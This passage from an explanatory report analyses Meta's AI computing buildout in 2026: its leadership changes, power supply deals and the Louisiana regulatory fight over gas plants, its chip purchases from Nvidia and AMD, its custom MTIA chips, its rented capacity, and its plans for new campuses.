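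To earn even 10% a year on $760 billion of data centers, Meta would need $76 billion of extra profit after depreciation and tax, which is 38% of its 2025 revenue. The required profit shrinks as the equipment loses book value, but Meta then has to buy replacements. So Burry is probably right that the return will fall, unless AI products earn far more than they did in January 2026. A lower return can still be worthwhile if total profit grows and each new investment earns more than it costs to finance. Burry's objection also applies to decisions Meta made well before the announcement, as Goldman pointed out.

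### Who runs it in December 2026

Janardhan, one of the three leaders, expects to leave early in 2027. He told employees in a memo on 11 November 2026 that it was time to "pass the baton". Quasim (2026) reports in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down* that he gave no specific reason. His successor is Dave Brown, who joined Meta in July 2026 after nearly 19 years at Amazon, where he worked on AWS, the division that rents computing capacity to other companies.

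Janardhan will help with the handover through the first quarter of 2027. Meta also gave him an advisory role on Meta Compute, and it isn't clear whether he will keep it after he leaves. If the handover stays on schedule, Brown will be responsible for construction during nearly four of the five years Meta has to reach tens of gigawatts.

Gross and Powell McCormick remain, but their roles may have shifted. EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, describes Powell McCormick as leading Meta Compute, Gross as its technical leader and Brown as running infrastructure within it. In January, Zuckerberg had named Janardhan and Gross as the leaders, with Janardhan in charge of the technical side and Powell McCormick working alongside them. Meta does not seem to have announced such a change, so the description may just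 be imprecise. If it is accurate, Powell McCormick, a former banker, now heads the organisation, which fits Dilg's idea of an investment portfolio better than the original arrangement.

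## Electricity for the data centers and the dispute over who pays, 2025 to 2026

Meta Compute needs tens of gigawatts of electricity for its data centers, but Meta can't decide alone how much it gets. Utilities have to build power lines and plants, and state regulators have to approve many of them and decide who pays. By December 2026, Meta had signed agreements for far more new power than had been built for it.

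### Where a gigawatt comes from

Most data centers rely on the grid, and a new substation can take years to build. In New Albany, Ohio, the home of Prometheus, Meta found an unused one. The local utility, AEP Ohio, had built it for an Intel chip factory, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* in the newsletter measuredai. The substation cost about $85 million and was almost complete in August 2025, but Intel had delayed the factory and will not need the power until 2031. AEP Ohio agreed to supply Meta with up to 250 megawatts from the substation through 2028, over four temporary lines that Meta pays to install and later remove.

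If the region's power plants can't meet the new demand, more are needed. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building gas plants for Meta and connecting them to the public grid.

A power plant on or beside the site avoids the grid. The energy company Williams started building one for the New Albany campus in June 2025 and aimed to finish it in November 2026. The plant may deliver at most 200 megawatts, but its 30 turbines and engines have a combined rating of 307.5 megawatts because it has no link to the regional grid and needs its own spares. The 200 megawatts and the supply from the Intel substation add up to 450 megawatts, less than half of the gigawatt planned for Prometheus. The rest presumably comes from the campus's older connections and from leased data centers nearby.

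Meta also signs contracts with power plants elsewhere on the grid. Some of the largest figures in its announcements come from these contracts, and these figures are the easiest to misread.

### What a contract for clean power changes

In a power purchase agreement, a buyer pays an agreed price for a plant's output over many years. The electricity flows into the common grid, and nobody can direct it to a particular building. Vistra (2026), one of Meta's nuclear suppliers, says the electricity from its plants will continue to go to the grid for all users.

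Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that produces that amount between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. On paper, solar power covers all of the site's use, but during the other 14 hours the site takes 1,400 megawatt-hours, 58% of its total, from whatever other power plants are running. The contract still does some good if the farm is new, because its midday surplus replaces power from other plants.

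Nuclear plants run day and night, so a nuclear contract mostly avoids this problem. But if the plant is already running, its output was already serving other customers. The contract then changes who pays for the power and who can claim it, and some other plant has to meet the new data center's demand.

Companies report emissions from their electricity use in two ways, based either on their electricity contracts or on the average emissions of the local grid. Meta's New Albany campus used 521,217 megawatt-hours in 2024. The emissions from that electricity were zero under the first method and 216,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the second. Both figures follow accepted accounting rules, but the second is closer to what power plants emitted to keep the campus running.

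### The nuclear agreements of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, three days before Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, Meta published agreements with Vistra and two reactor developers, Oklo and TerraPower. Meta (2026) put the total at up to 6.6 GW by 2035, a third of it from plants that are already running.

| Source | Capacity | Status in January 2026 | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio (Vistra) | 2,176 MW | Operating | From December 2026 and December 2027 |
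| Upgrades at these two plants and Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania (Vistra) | 433 MW | Planned | 2031 to 2034 |
| Reactors in Pike County, Ohio (Oklo) | 1,200 MW | Planned | 2030 to 2034 |
| First two Natrium reactors (TerraPower) | 690 MW | Planned, no site | From 2032 |
| Six more Natrium reactors (TerraPower) | 2,070 MW | Meta has rights to the energy | By 2035 |

Unbuilt reactors make up 60% of the total, and Meta has only optional rights to about half of those. Even if every company meets its schedule, the agreements will add no new supply before 2030, although Meta planned to start Prometheus in 2026.

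The Vistra contracts are the most certain. *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, gave the delivery dates on a February earnings call and said the plants would operate as they do today. Each contract lasts 20 years, but Davis-Besse's license expires in 2037. If that plant's contract term starts with the first delivery, about half of it depends on a license extension that Vistra had only begun to plan.

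Vistra noted that the plants had been on track to retire as recently as 2020. By 2026 they were probably no longer at risk of closing, since Vistra had agreed in 2023 to buy them and all three had already received one license extension. Meta therefore deserves more credit for the upgrades, and for any further extension, than for the power it will buy over the next ten years.

Oklo has the harder task of the two developers. In 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied its application for a 1.5-megawatt reactor, according to Nuclear News' *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). Oklo has changed the planned size several times since then, and its first reactor, in Idaho, is now rated at 75 megawatts. Oklo plans to open the first phase of the Ohio site as early as 2030 and to reach 1.2 gigawatts by 2034, which would require 16 reactors of that size.

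In November, Oklo announced contracts for enough enriched uranium to run up to five reactors for several years, with deliveries from 2029 (Oklo, 2026). It is using Meta's advance payment for power to help buy the fuel. Five reactors would provide 375 megawatts, less than a third of the capacity planned for Ohio, and Oklo also plans to use some of the fuel for Idaho and other projects. Its supplier, Centrus, still has to build new enrichment capacity.

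TerraPower was further along. It had started building its first plant, in Wyoming, which it expects to complete in 2030, and the regulator finished the plant's safety evaluation in December 2025. TerraPower (2026) puts the output of Meta's eight reactors at up to 4 GW, because each can store energy and raise its output from 345 to 500 MW for over five hours. The storage shifts energy to more useful hours but doesn't add any, so 2.8 GW, the reactors' combined output without the boost, is the better number.

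Cost is another obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deals Need $14 Billion in New Reactors, BloombergNEF Says* (2026) estimates that Oklo and TerraPower will need to invest more than $14 billion to build the 1.2 GW in Ohio and the first two Natrium reactors, or about $7.4 billion per gigawatt. Entergy's first gas plants for Meta cost about $1.4 billion per gigawatt, though they also need fuel for decades. Both figures are far below the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of computing. Meta could therefore lose far more from chips without electricity than from expensive electricity, which probably explains why it is signing contracts for several kinds of power at once.

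### Gas plants for Louisiana

Entergy chose gas to power Meta's Louisiana campus. On 20 August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the elected body that regulates the state's utilities, approved three plants of 754 megawatts each, along with a transmission line and a substation. The plants total 2,262 megawatts and cost $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

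The commission approved the plants in August by a vote of 4-1. Walmart, the Sierra Club, a renewable energy association and the commission's staff backed the settlement, while other environmental groups, consumer advocates and industrial customers opposed it, The Center Square reports. Foster Campbell, the commissioner for northeast Louisiana, said he was for it "1,000%". The commission had originally expected to vote in October, the deadline for its administrative law judge to settle disputes with the opponents, according to News From The States (2025), so the August vote came before that process had finished.

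The Lens reports that Meta will subsidize the plants for their first 15 years and that other customers will bear the costs after that. Entergy has started building two of the three plants, which total about 1,500 megawatts, according to Louisiana Economic Development.

Under an agreement of 27 March 2026, Meta would finance seven more gas plants, bringing the total to ten, with a combined capacity of 7.5 GW. Fortune (2026) put this at more than 30% of Louisiana's existing grid capacity. Meta also agreed to help fund up to 2.5 GW of renewable energy and batteries. On 15 April the commission voted 4-1 to fast-track the application and set the decision for December, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal* (2026).

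### Ohio's minimum-demand tariff

Intel's idle substation is an example of the risk utilities take with very large customers. The utility has to build first, and the customer may arrive late or need less power than it requested. AEP Ohio's data center tariff, which the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved, puts most of this risk on the customer by charging it for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves.

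A customer that reserves 500 megawatts pays for at least 425, even if its demand peaks at 300. If its demand peaks at 450, it pays for 450. Under its contract at the Intel substation, Meta pays for at least 212.5 of its 250 megawatts. The minimum charge also discourages companies from reserving capacity they may never need.

The minimum protects other customers from most of the cost of unused lines and substations. When the customer peaks at 300 megawatts, the others pay for at most 75 megawatts of unused capacity, instead of the 200 megawatts they would pay for without the minimum.

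The tariff does much less to limit the price of the electricity itself. Ohio belongs to PJM, a regional grid and wholesale market that covers all or part of 13 states. When demand in PJM grows faster than supply, prices rise for every customer, even if each data center pays its own bill in full. For example, if new data centers raised the wholesale price by $5 per megawatt-hour, the annual bill for a household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would rise by about $52, and the 85% rule would not reduce that increase. The rule also does not cover costs that remain after a customer's contract ends.

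The Williams plant reduces demand in the electricity market somewhat by supplying up to 200 megawatts that Meta would otherwise draw from PJM. But it adds to demand for the gas that other power plants and households buy.

### Does Meta pay the full cost?

According to Meta (2026), the company pays the full costs of the energy its data centers use and of the grid equipment they need, "so they aren't passed on to consumers". It also supports tariffs like Ohio's. Meta published these statements in March. On 8 October it published *Debunking the Biggest Data Center Myths* (2026), in which the content creator Tom Shaw disputes three common beliefs about data centers.

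In Ohio, Meta's claim largely holds for network costs but leaves out the company's effect on market prices. In Louisiana, the claim is weak because Meta's support for the first three gas plants ends after 15 years, while gas plants commonly last 30 years or more. If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will still be outstanding when that support ends.

Other customers could benefit if the state's demand has grown in 15 years, because they would need the plants and half the cost would already be paid. But if Meta has left or uses much less power, they would be paying for plants built for Meta that it no longer needs. Seven more plants would cost about $7.5 billion at the price of the first three. On the same terms, about $3.7 billion of that would still be unpaid after 15 years, though Meta's payment terms for those plants may differ.

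Entergy argues that Meta's presence will make bills "lower than they otherwise would have been", according to Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth*. The reasoning is sound in principle, because a large new customer can pay part of a utility's fixed costs, such as existing lines and staff. For example, $100 million of fixed costs adds one cent to each kilowatt-hour when spread over 10 terawatt-hours of sales, but only two thirds of a cent if a new customer raises sales to 15 terawatt-hours. This only helps, however, if the new customer also covers all the costs it adds, including those that fall after year 15.

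Paul Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, rejects Entergy's claim in his column *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* (2026), writing that the promised benefit doesn't hold up when the proposal is examined closely. Neither side is neutral, since his organization is an opponent in the case and Entergy earns a return on what it builds. Either way, Meta's claim is too broad. Meta may well pay everything on its own bill, but it can't promise that other people's bills won't rise because of its demand, or after its contract ends.

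### Emissions and water

The New Albany campus used an average of about 59 megawatts in 2024. Running at a full gigawatt all year would take 17 times as much electricity and, at the same emissions per megawatt-hour, cause about 3.6 million tonnes of location-based emissions. Meta's contracts could still reduce the reported amount to zero. Measuredai counts 836 megawatts of solar and wind under contract for the campus, of which 396 were operating in 2026.

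The Williams plant has an emissions limit of about 1.5 million US tons a year, more than six times the campus's 2024 location-based emissions. Actual emissions should be lower, since the limit is based on heavier use than is likely for a 200-megawatt plant. Ohio's air permit lists the plant and the campus as separate sources, so the plant's emissions are assigned to Williams' subsidiary for permit purposes, even though they come from generating power for Meta.

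Louisiana is the larger problem. A modern gas plant like those Entergy is building emits roughly 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If all ten plants ran at 70% of capacity, they would emit about 17 million tonnes a year. The 2.5 GW of renewables and batteries would offset little of that. Even if all of it were solar, which typically averages about a quarter of its rated output, it would generate about 12% as much electricity as the gas plants. Meta could still report zero emissions by signing more contracts elsewhere, but the gas plants would remain in Louisiana for decades.

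The objection about water is weaker, at least where Meta's numbers are available. The company says its New Albany site uses less than half the water of an average golf course in the southwestern United States. According to Meta's 2024 data, the site withdrew 86 million liters (23 million gallons), about as much as 200 American households use in a year at 300 gallons a day each. All the data centers in New Albany together peak at about 8 million gallons a day, half of what the city has contracted for. These figures exclude the water that power plants use, and the 2024 figure predates most of Prometheus.

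Lyons (2026), in *The Water Fight Over Data Centers Is a Distraction*, argues on similar grounds that the grid deserves more attention than water. That seems right for the total amount of water used, but residents can have other complaints. Potts (2026), in *They Retired Here for a Country Idyll. But Meta Had Other Plans*, describes Jeff and Beverly Morris, a Georgia couple who have brown water and only one usable bathroom out of three, problems they did not have before Meta's data center came. The timing doesn't prove that Meta caused the problems. But low consumption doesn't address a complaint about dirty water, and neither does Meta's goal of restoring more water than it consumes by 2030. Meta's $550 million of spending on water and sewer systems across its data center communities is more relevant, though it doesn't show what happened at the Morrises' house.

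### Secrecy and the December vote

Meta announced in July 2026 that the campus would grow to 5 GW, and its ten gas plants would have a combined capacity of 7.5 GW. If the 5 GW is IT power alone, the whole site would need 6 to 7 GW at Epoch AI's usual ratios of total power to IT power, and the remaining capacity would be a reasonable reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. If the 5 GW includes cooling, the plants could produce 50% more than the campus can use, and other customers might have to pay for the surplus.

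Two opponents, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked for a subpoena that could have settled this. In July the commission's administrative law judge ordered Meta to hand over evidence of the campus's electricity needs and the investment and permanent jobs it would bring. Meta was not a party to the case. Entergy's application names the customer as Evest, and Meta appeared only to fight the subpoena, according to the transcript of the 12 August meeting of the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026).

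At that meeting the chairman, Eric Skrmetta, proposed waiting until September. Davante Lewis, who had voted against the first three plants, objected that a delay could kill the subpoena. In the earlier case, the judge had thrown out a similar subpoena because it came too close to the hearing, and the next hearing was due in October. Lewis also complained that the commission had fast-tracked the application at Entergy's request and was now slowing down when that suited Entergy and Meta. Lewis got an immediate vote, but the commission rejected the judge's ruling 3-1, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026).

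In response to concerns about transparency, Meta says it publishes the yearly energy use of each operating data center and detailed data on water. These disclosures are useful, and the New Albany numbers above come from them. But they come after a site has opened, and Louisiana's commissioners have to decide on the power plants before then.

The day before the subpoena vote, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tracked changes* that Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions supporting Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. This weakens the case for trusting the commissioners' judgment in place of published evidence, though it doesn't show that they were wrong on the merits.

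The Louisiana commission is scheduled to vote on the seven plants on 16 December 2026. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote because, they say, the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public. The commission has so far mostly sped up Meta's plans, while local resistance elsewhere has stopped or slowed many data centers. Lyons cites an estimate that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

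A refusal in December would not stop the campus from opening. At full output, the three approved plants could supply 1.6 to 1.9 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI projects 1.63 GW at the campus in 2028. But roughly 3 GW of the planned campus would have no approved power plants to supply it.

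## Chips and rented capacity, February to September 2026

Meta could not get enough chips in 2026. Susan Li said in July that even Meta's core business had many profitable uses for additional compute, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta buys chips from Nvidia and AMD, designs its own, and rents capacity from other companies. It had decided to rent as well as build before Meta Compute existed. Meta (2025) told investors in October 2025 that its needs had grown again since the previous quarter, and that it would meet them partly through contracts with cloud providers.

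### Buying, designing and renting

Buying chips adds computing capacity quickly only if Meta has a finished building with power. At the Louisiana campus, the cluster is planned to start more than three years after groundbreaking. Meta pays for the chips up front, including the chipmaker's profit, but decides for itself what runs on them and when to replace them.

Meta also installs chips of its own design in the same kind of building. These chips take years to develop, and most of the development cost is the same however many Meta makes. Suppose a design costs $500 million. That adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if Meta makes 50,000, but only $1,000 if it makes 500,000. Custom chips therefore make sense for a company like Meta, which has an enormous amount of one kind of computing work.

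When Meta rents capacity, another company has already found the land and power, or at least started to. In a lease, Meta rents the building and installs its own chips, while in a cloud contract the supplier owns the chips too.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Control | If demand falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Months with a powered building, years without one | High up front, including the chipmaker's profit | High, within what chipmakers sell | Meta owns chips that lose value, but it can reuse them or sell their capacity |
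| Designing chips | Years before the first one works | High fixed cost, low cost per chip in large numbers | Highest | Meta has also lost the design cost, and the chips suit fewer outside users |
| Renting capacity | Fastest if the supplier has power | Spread over years, including the supplier's interest and profit | Lowest | Meta owes the rent until the contract ends |

Renting protects Meta from falling demand only if the contract is short, and a supplier that borrows billions to build for one customer will rarely offer a short contract. If Meta rented a gigawatt for five years at $10 billion a year and stopped needing it after two, it would have paid $20 billion, still owe $30 billion, and own nothing. If it had bought the gigawatt for $38 billion, Epoch AI's estimate, the servers would still have a book value of about $16.5 billion after two years, and Meta would have a building that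 could take new ones.

### The orders with Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement with Meta on 17 February 2026. It covers "millions" of Blackwell GPUs and their successor, Rubin, along with networking equipment and Nvidia's Grace CPUs, according to TechInformed's *Meta commits to millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs*. For Vera, the CPU that follows Grace, the companies mentioned only the "potential for large-scale deployment in 2027". SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) described the order as millions of Rubin GPUs and a similar number of Grace CPUs. That is more than Nvidia had promised, since its "millions" includes Blackwell GPUs.

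The announcement gives no price, yearly quantities or minimum order, but "millions" of GPUs implies roughly two million or more. Meta's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs draw about 140 kilowatts, so two million GPUs would need about 3.9 GW before storage, other computing equipment and cooling. That is more capacity than Meta planned to add from all suppliers in 2026. At Epoch AI's price, the servers and networking would cost over $100 billion. SiliconANGLE's estimate that the deal was worth "billions" looks far too low if Meta takes the full amount.

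AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced an agreement with Meta a week later. Velazquez's *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions* (2026) reports that Meta plans to use up to 6 GW of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several generations. The first gigawatt will use a version of AMD's MI450 chip customized for Meta, with shipments starting in the second half of 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises AMD in Partnership With Meta to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*. Meta will also be a lead customer for AMD's next CPUs. According to the headline of Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to 100 billion* (2026), the deal could be worth up to $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that all servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so the AMD figure probably excludes much of the equipment around the chips.

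AMD also gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. Buying all of them would cost Meta $1.6 million.

AMD will release the first batch of shares to Meta once it has shipped the first gigawatt, and more as Meta's purchases grow to six gigawatts. According to ICT Business' *AMD signs major chip deal with Meta Platforms*, AMD's share price also has to reach set levels, and Meta has to meet technical and commercial milestones. The warrant expires in February 2031, so Meta would have to take an average of about 1.3 GW a year from mid-2026 to collect every share.

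The warrant works like a discount that grows with AMD's share price. If Meta spent the full $100 billion and AMD's shares were at $200, the warrant would return $32 billion, or almost a third of what Meta spent. The discount comes at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, who each end up with a smaller part of the company. They don't seem to have objected, as AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the announcement.

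Meta probably has to buy much less than the headlines imply. The phrase "up to" and the staged warrant suggest that Meta can stop before six gigawatts, though it would lose the remaining shares. Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments on 31 March 2026, after both announcements, according to the note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in its quarterly filing. If the AMD order and two million Nvidia GPUs were all firm, they would take up more than $200 billion of that, leaving little for cloud capacity, which Meta lists first among the things the commitments cover. Most of the later gigawatts were therefore probably planned but not firmly ordered.

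A second GPU supplier helps Meta bargain with Nvidia and gives it an alternative if one company's chips are late. But Meta has to adapt its software to each new design and find the faults that only appear when tens of thousands of chips work together. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, by Paul, Cherney and Nellis, quotes an internal Meta memo that Reuters saw in July 2026. The memo described adopting the latest GPUs at Meta's size as "a heavy lift" that "has cost us time".

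### Meta's own chips

Meta calls its chips MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. The version it revealed in 2024 could only run ranking and recommendation models, the systems that choose posts and ads. On 11 March 2026 Meta presented four successors.

| Chip | Main use | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | In production |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Generative AI inference | Lab testing complete |
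| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

The uses come from AI Productivity's *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips*, and the status of each chip comes from The Spokesman-Review. Chip companies usually wait a year or more between new AI chips, but Meta plans to release one about every six months through 2027 by developing several generations in parallel. This gives each design less time to earn back its cost before the next one replaces it.

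A GPU has to suit thousands of customers, including ones whose models don't exist yet. Meta can design chips for its own ranking models, leaving out circuits they don't need and using the space and power for what they use most. It also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the MTIA 300 has its calculating units on one small piece of silicon, its networking on two others, and stacks of fast memory beside them. The calculating part includes spare units, so Meta can still use a chip if a few units have manufacturing defects.

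Memory matters especially for inference. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the chip has to read most of the model's numbers from memory. The speed of that reading, called memory bandwidth, often limits the speed of the answer. The MTIA 300 can read 6.1 terabytes a second, and Meta designed the MTIA 500 to read 27.6. If a model's numbers take up 200 gigabytes, the MTIA 300 can go through them about 30 times a second and the MTIA 500 about 138 times. (Chips answer many users during each pass, so the number of answers is much higher than this.)

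A GPU can usually run a new kind of model after some reprogramming, but a specialized chip with the wrong balance of memory and calculation for that model can't be corrected until the next generation. Nvidia's chips also come with software that most AI researchers already know. This is probably why none of the four MTIA chips is meant for training large language models. Meta still depends on GPUs for that training, which Zuckerberg said in July takes a "substantial amount" of its compute.

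Meta's own chips depend on other companies too. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps design them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC also makes the leading GPUs of both Nvidia and AMD, so a shortage of its factory capacity would affect all of Meta's chips at once, as would a shortage of memory. When Meta raised its spending forecast in April 2026, Zuckerberg attributed most of the increase to component costs, especially memory. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that no company can become an "AI titan" while it relies on someone else's chips. By that standard Meta will not become one soon, because it depends on Broadcom and TSMC for Iris, the chip meant to replace Nvidia's.

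A better case for the program is that it gives Meta a choice. Li called custom chips a source of "supply chain leverage". Nvidia has more reason to offer a good price if Meta can move some of its work elsewhere. This works only if the chips are good and Meta can get a lot of them. On the April call, Zuckerberg said Meta was rolling out more than a gigawatt of its own chips with Broadcom (Meta, 2026). That is a lot for a program that Reuters said had floundered since it began more than five years earlier. SiliconANGLE had also seen the Nvidia order in February as a reason to doubt the program. The rollout is still small compared with the 6 GW that AMD might supply.

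According to the July memo, six weeks of testing found no major problems with the Iris chip and cleared it for production from September 2026. The production date was the more important news, because Meta had already announced in March that lab testing was complete.

It is uncertain whether Meta kept to that date. It doesn't seem to have announced the start of production, and a company can start or postpone manufacturing without saying so. Even if production started on time, few Iris chips can have reached Meta's servers by December, because an advanced chip spends around three months in the factory, and the manufacturer then has to join it to its memory and test it. Iris won't matter for Meta's capacity until 2027 at the earliest, when Meta also plans to deploy both of Iris's successors.

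### Capacity from Crusoe and the cloud companies

In June 2026 Meta made agreements with Crusoe, which developed OpenAI's Abilene site, for about 1.6 GW of capacity in Texas and Missouri. If that figure is IT power, building it would cost about $61 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt.

Meta also rents computing capacity from Google and from CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies that specialize in Nvidia GPUs. In late 2025, Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031 and one with Nebius worth about $3 billion over five years.

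Meta's non-cancelable commitments, mostly for cloud capacity and technical infrastructure, rose from $237.67 billion at the end of March 2026 to $349.31 billion at the end of June, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. The three-month increase of about $112 billion equals more than half of Meta's revenue for all of 2025.

At the end of March, Meta also had $182.88 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers and space in other companies' buildings. By the end of June the figure was about $279 billion, and in July Meta added about $68 billion of data center leases that start in 2027 and 2028. Some of the leases run for 30 years, more than five times Meta's estimate of a server's useful life.

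Meta signs such long contracts mainly to get capacity soon. Li told analysts in July that near-term capacity was worth more than long-term capacity, and that Meta was planning to maximize its capacity in 2026 and 2027. She said Meta was securing land and power for 2028 and later, but waiting to decide on chip purchases until it knew what it needed.

This is a sensible way to build, but it applies more to Meta's own sites than to its contracts. Of the $349 billion, $53.52 billion is due in the rest of 2026 and $81.65 billion in 2027. The remaining $214 billion, or 61%, is due after 2027, in the years for which Li wanted flexibility. If demand disappoints, Meta can delay buying servers for Louisiana but must still make those payments on schedule.

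Even a binding contract doesn't guarantee that capacity will arrive. BTW Media's *Meta 279 billion AI infrastructure lease commitments* notes that the landlord may get its grid connection or transformers late, and that Meta doesn't disclose how well its contracts protect it from delays. The building may also be unsuitable for the chips by the time it opens, a problem Meta has already had in its own older data centers, which lack liquid cooling for Blackwell GPUs.

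Rented cloud capacity adds to Meta's expenses almost immediately, unlike purchased servers. Meta had warned in January that infrastructure, including cloud contracts, would cause most of its growth in expenses in 2026. In the second quarter, total expenses were 55% higher than a year earlier, and Li named "third-party AI token costs" as one of the causes. These are fees for using competitors' AI models, usually charged per token (a short piece of text), and they cover the compute needed to run the models.

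Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked Zuckerberg why Meta was renting capacity from others while considering offers for its own, and whether the reason was timing or which chips suited which work. Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". High demand doesn't explain why Meta would both buy and sell capacity. Timing is the most likely reason, since a company that signs for gigawatts years ahead will sometimes have too much and sometimes too little.

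### The plan for 14 gigawatts

The July memo also gave the clearest figures yet for Meta's total capacity. Meta planned to have 7 GW of computing infrastructure in 2026 and 14 GW in 2027. It had added 1 GW in the first half of 2026 and expected to add 2.5 GW more by the end of the year.

Reuters first gave the last figure as 5.5 GW and then corrected it. With the original number, Meta would have been adding 6.5 GW in a single year, almost its entire total. The corrected figure means Meta must have started 2026 with about 3.5 GW and plans to double its capacity twice in two years.

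| Period | Added | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 (implied) | | 3.5 GW |
| First half of 2026 | 1 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Second half of 2026 (forecast) | 2.5 GW | 7 GW |
| 2027 (plan) | 7 GW | 14 GW |

Meta's expansion accelerates most in the second half of 2026, when the company has to add capacity two and a half times as fast as in the first half. The pace for 2027 averages 3.5 GW every six months, only 40% higher than in the second half of 2026.

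Paul and colleagues don't specify whether the totals include rented capacity, data centers that do little AI work, or the power used for cooling. The totals probably cover Meta's whole fleet, including ordinary data centers, because 3.5 GW is hard to reach with AI clusters alone. At the end of 2025, Prometheus had not opened, and the five buildings that Meta had converted into its AI cluster had only 100 to 200 MW between them. Meta owned and operated 32 data centers in April 2026, and 3.5 GW spread across them comes to about 110 MW each, which is within the range for the converted site. This comparison is rough because the sites differ in size.

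The totals for 2027 very probably include rented capacity as well. Prometheus and the new El Paso data center are each planned at 1 GW, and Epoch AI projects 1.63 GW for Louisiana in 2028. Even if all three reached those capacities in 2027, they would supply only about a quarter of 14 GW.

Meta's budget supports the same conclusion. Seven gigawatts of new AI capacity would cost $266 billion at Epoch AI's price, nearly twice the $137.5 billion midpoint of the range Meta gave in July for its 2026 capital expenditure. If Meta spent that much again in 2027, it could pay for about 3.6 GW itself and would need about 3.4 GW from other companies. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted contracts for more than 5 GW that Meta signed in the first half of 2026. The plan is therefore feasible in theory if about two thirds of that capacity opens by the end of 2027, but this will be difficult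 because the landlords are waiting for the same transformers and grid connections as everyone else.

Meta's plan is harder to compare with outside estimates of AI capacity, because those estimates cover less. The planned 14 GW seems unlikely to be all AI equipment, since that would give one company almost as much in 2027 as the 15.1 GW that all the sites in Epoch AI's database had in late 2026. If the figure includes the ordinary fleet and cooling, Meta's AI capacity could be several gigawatts smaller. Subtracting the 3.5 GW that Meta had before 2026 leaves 10.5 GW. If that is total site power, dividing it by 1.2, Epoch AI's default ratio of site power to IT power for hyperscalers, gives about 8.8 GW of IT power. Some of the older data centers also run AI, so this is closer to a cautious estimate than a precise one.

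Meta has not adopted 14 GW as a public target. On the July earnings call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley mentioned the reported doubling and asked what it meant for spending in 2027. Li didn't dispute the figure, but she gave no forecast and said Meta was "still working through what our capacities are going to be".

If Meta reaches 14 GW in 2027 and counts the same things toward Zuckerberg's goal of "tens of gigawatts" this decade, it would need only 6 GW more over the following three years to reach 20, which is less than it plans to add in 2027 alone. The goal looks much easier on this count than it did in January, partly because Meta is building and renting so quickly, and partly because several gigawatts of the total would be data centers it already had.

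## Louisiana, Texas and Alberta: the new campuses, 2024 to July 2026

Meta will probably have to rent much of the capacity it plans to add by the end of 2027, because its own new campuses mostly open later. Between December 2024 and July 2026, it committed to four campuses that should each reach at least 1 GW, in Richland Parish, Louisiana; El Paso, Texas; Lebanon, Indiana; and Sturgeon County, Alberta. Together they would have 8 GW of capacity, 5 GW of it in Louisiana.

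### The Louisiana campus grows fivefold

Richland Parish, the Louisiana equivalent of a county, has about 20,000 people and is one of the poorest parishes in the state. In December 2024 Meta announced a $10 billion data center there, with four million square feet of floor space on 2,250 acres. Meta expected construction to last until 2030, according to ITPro's *Meta just unveiled plans to spend $10 billion*.

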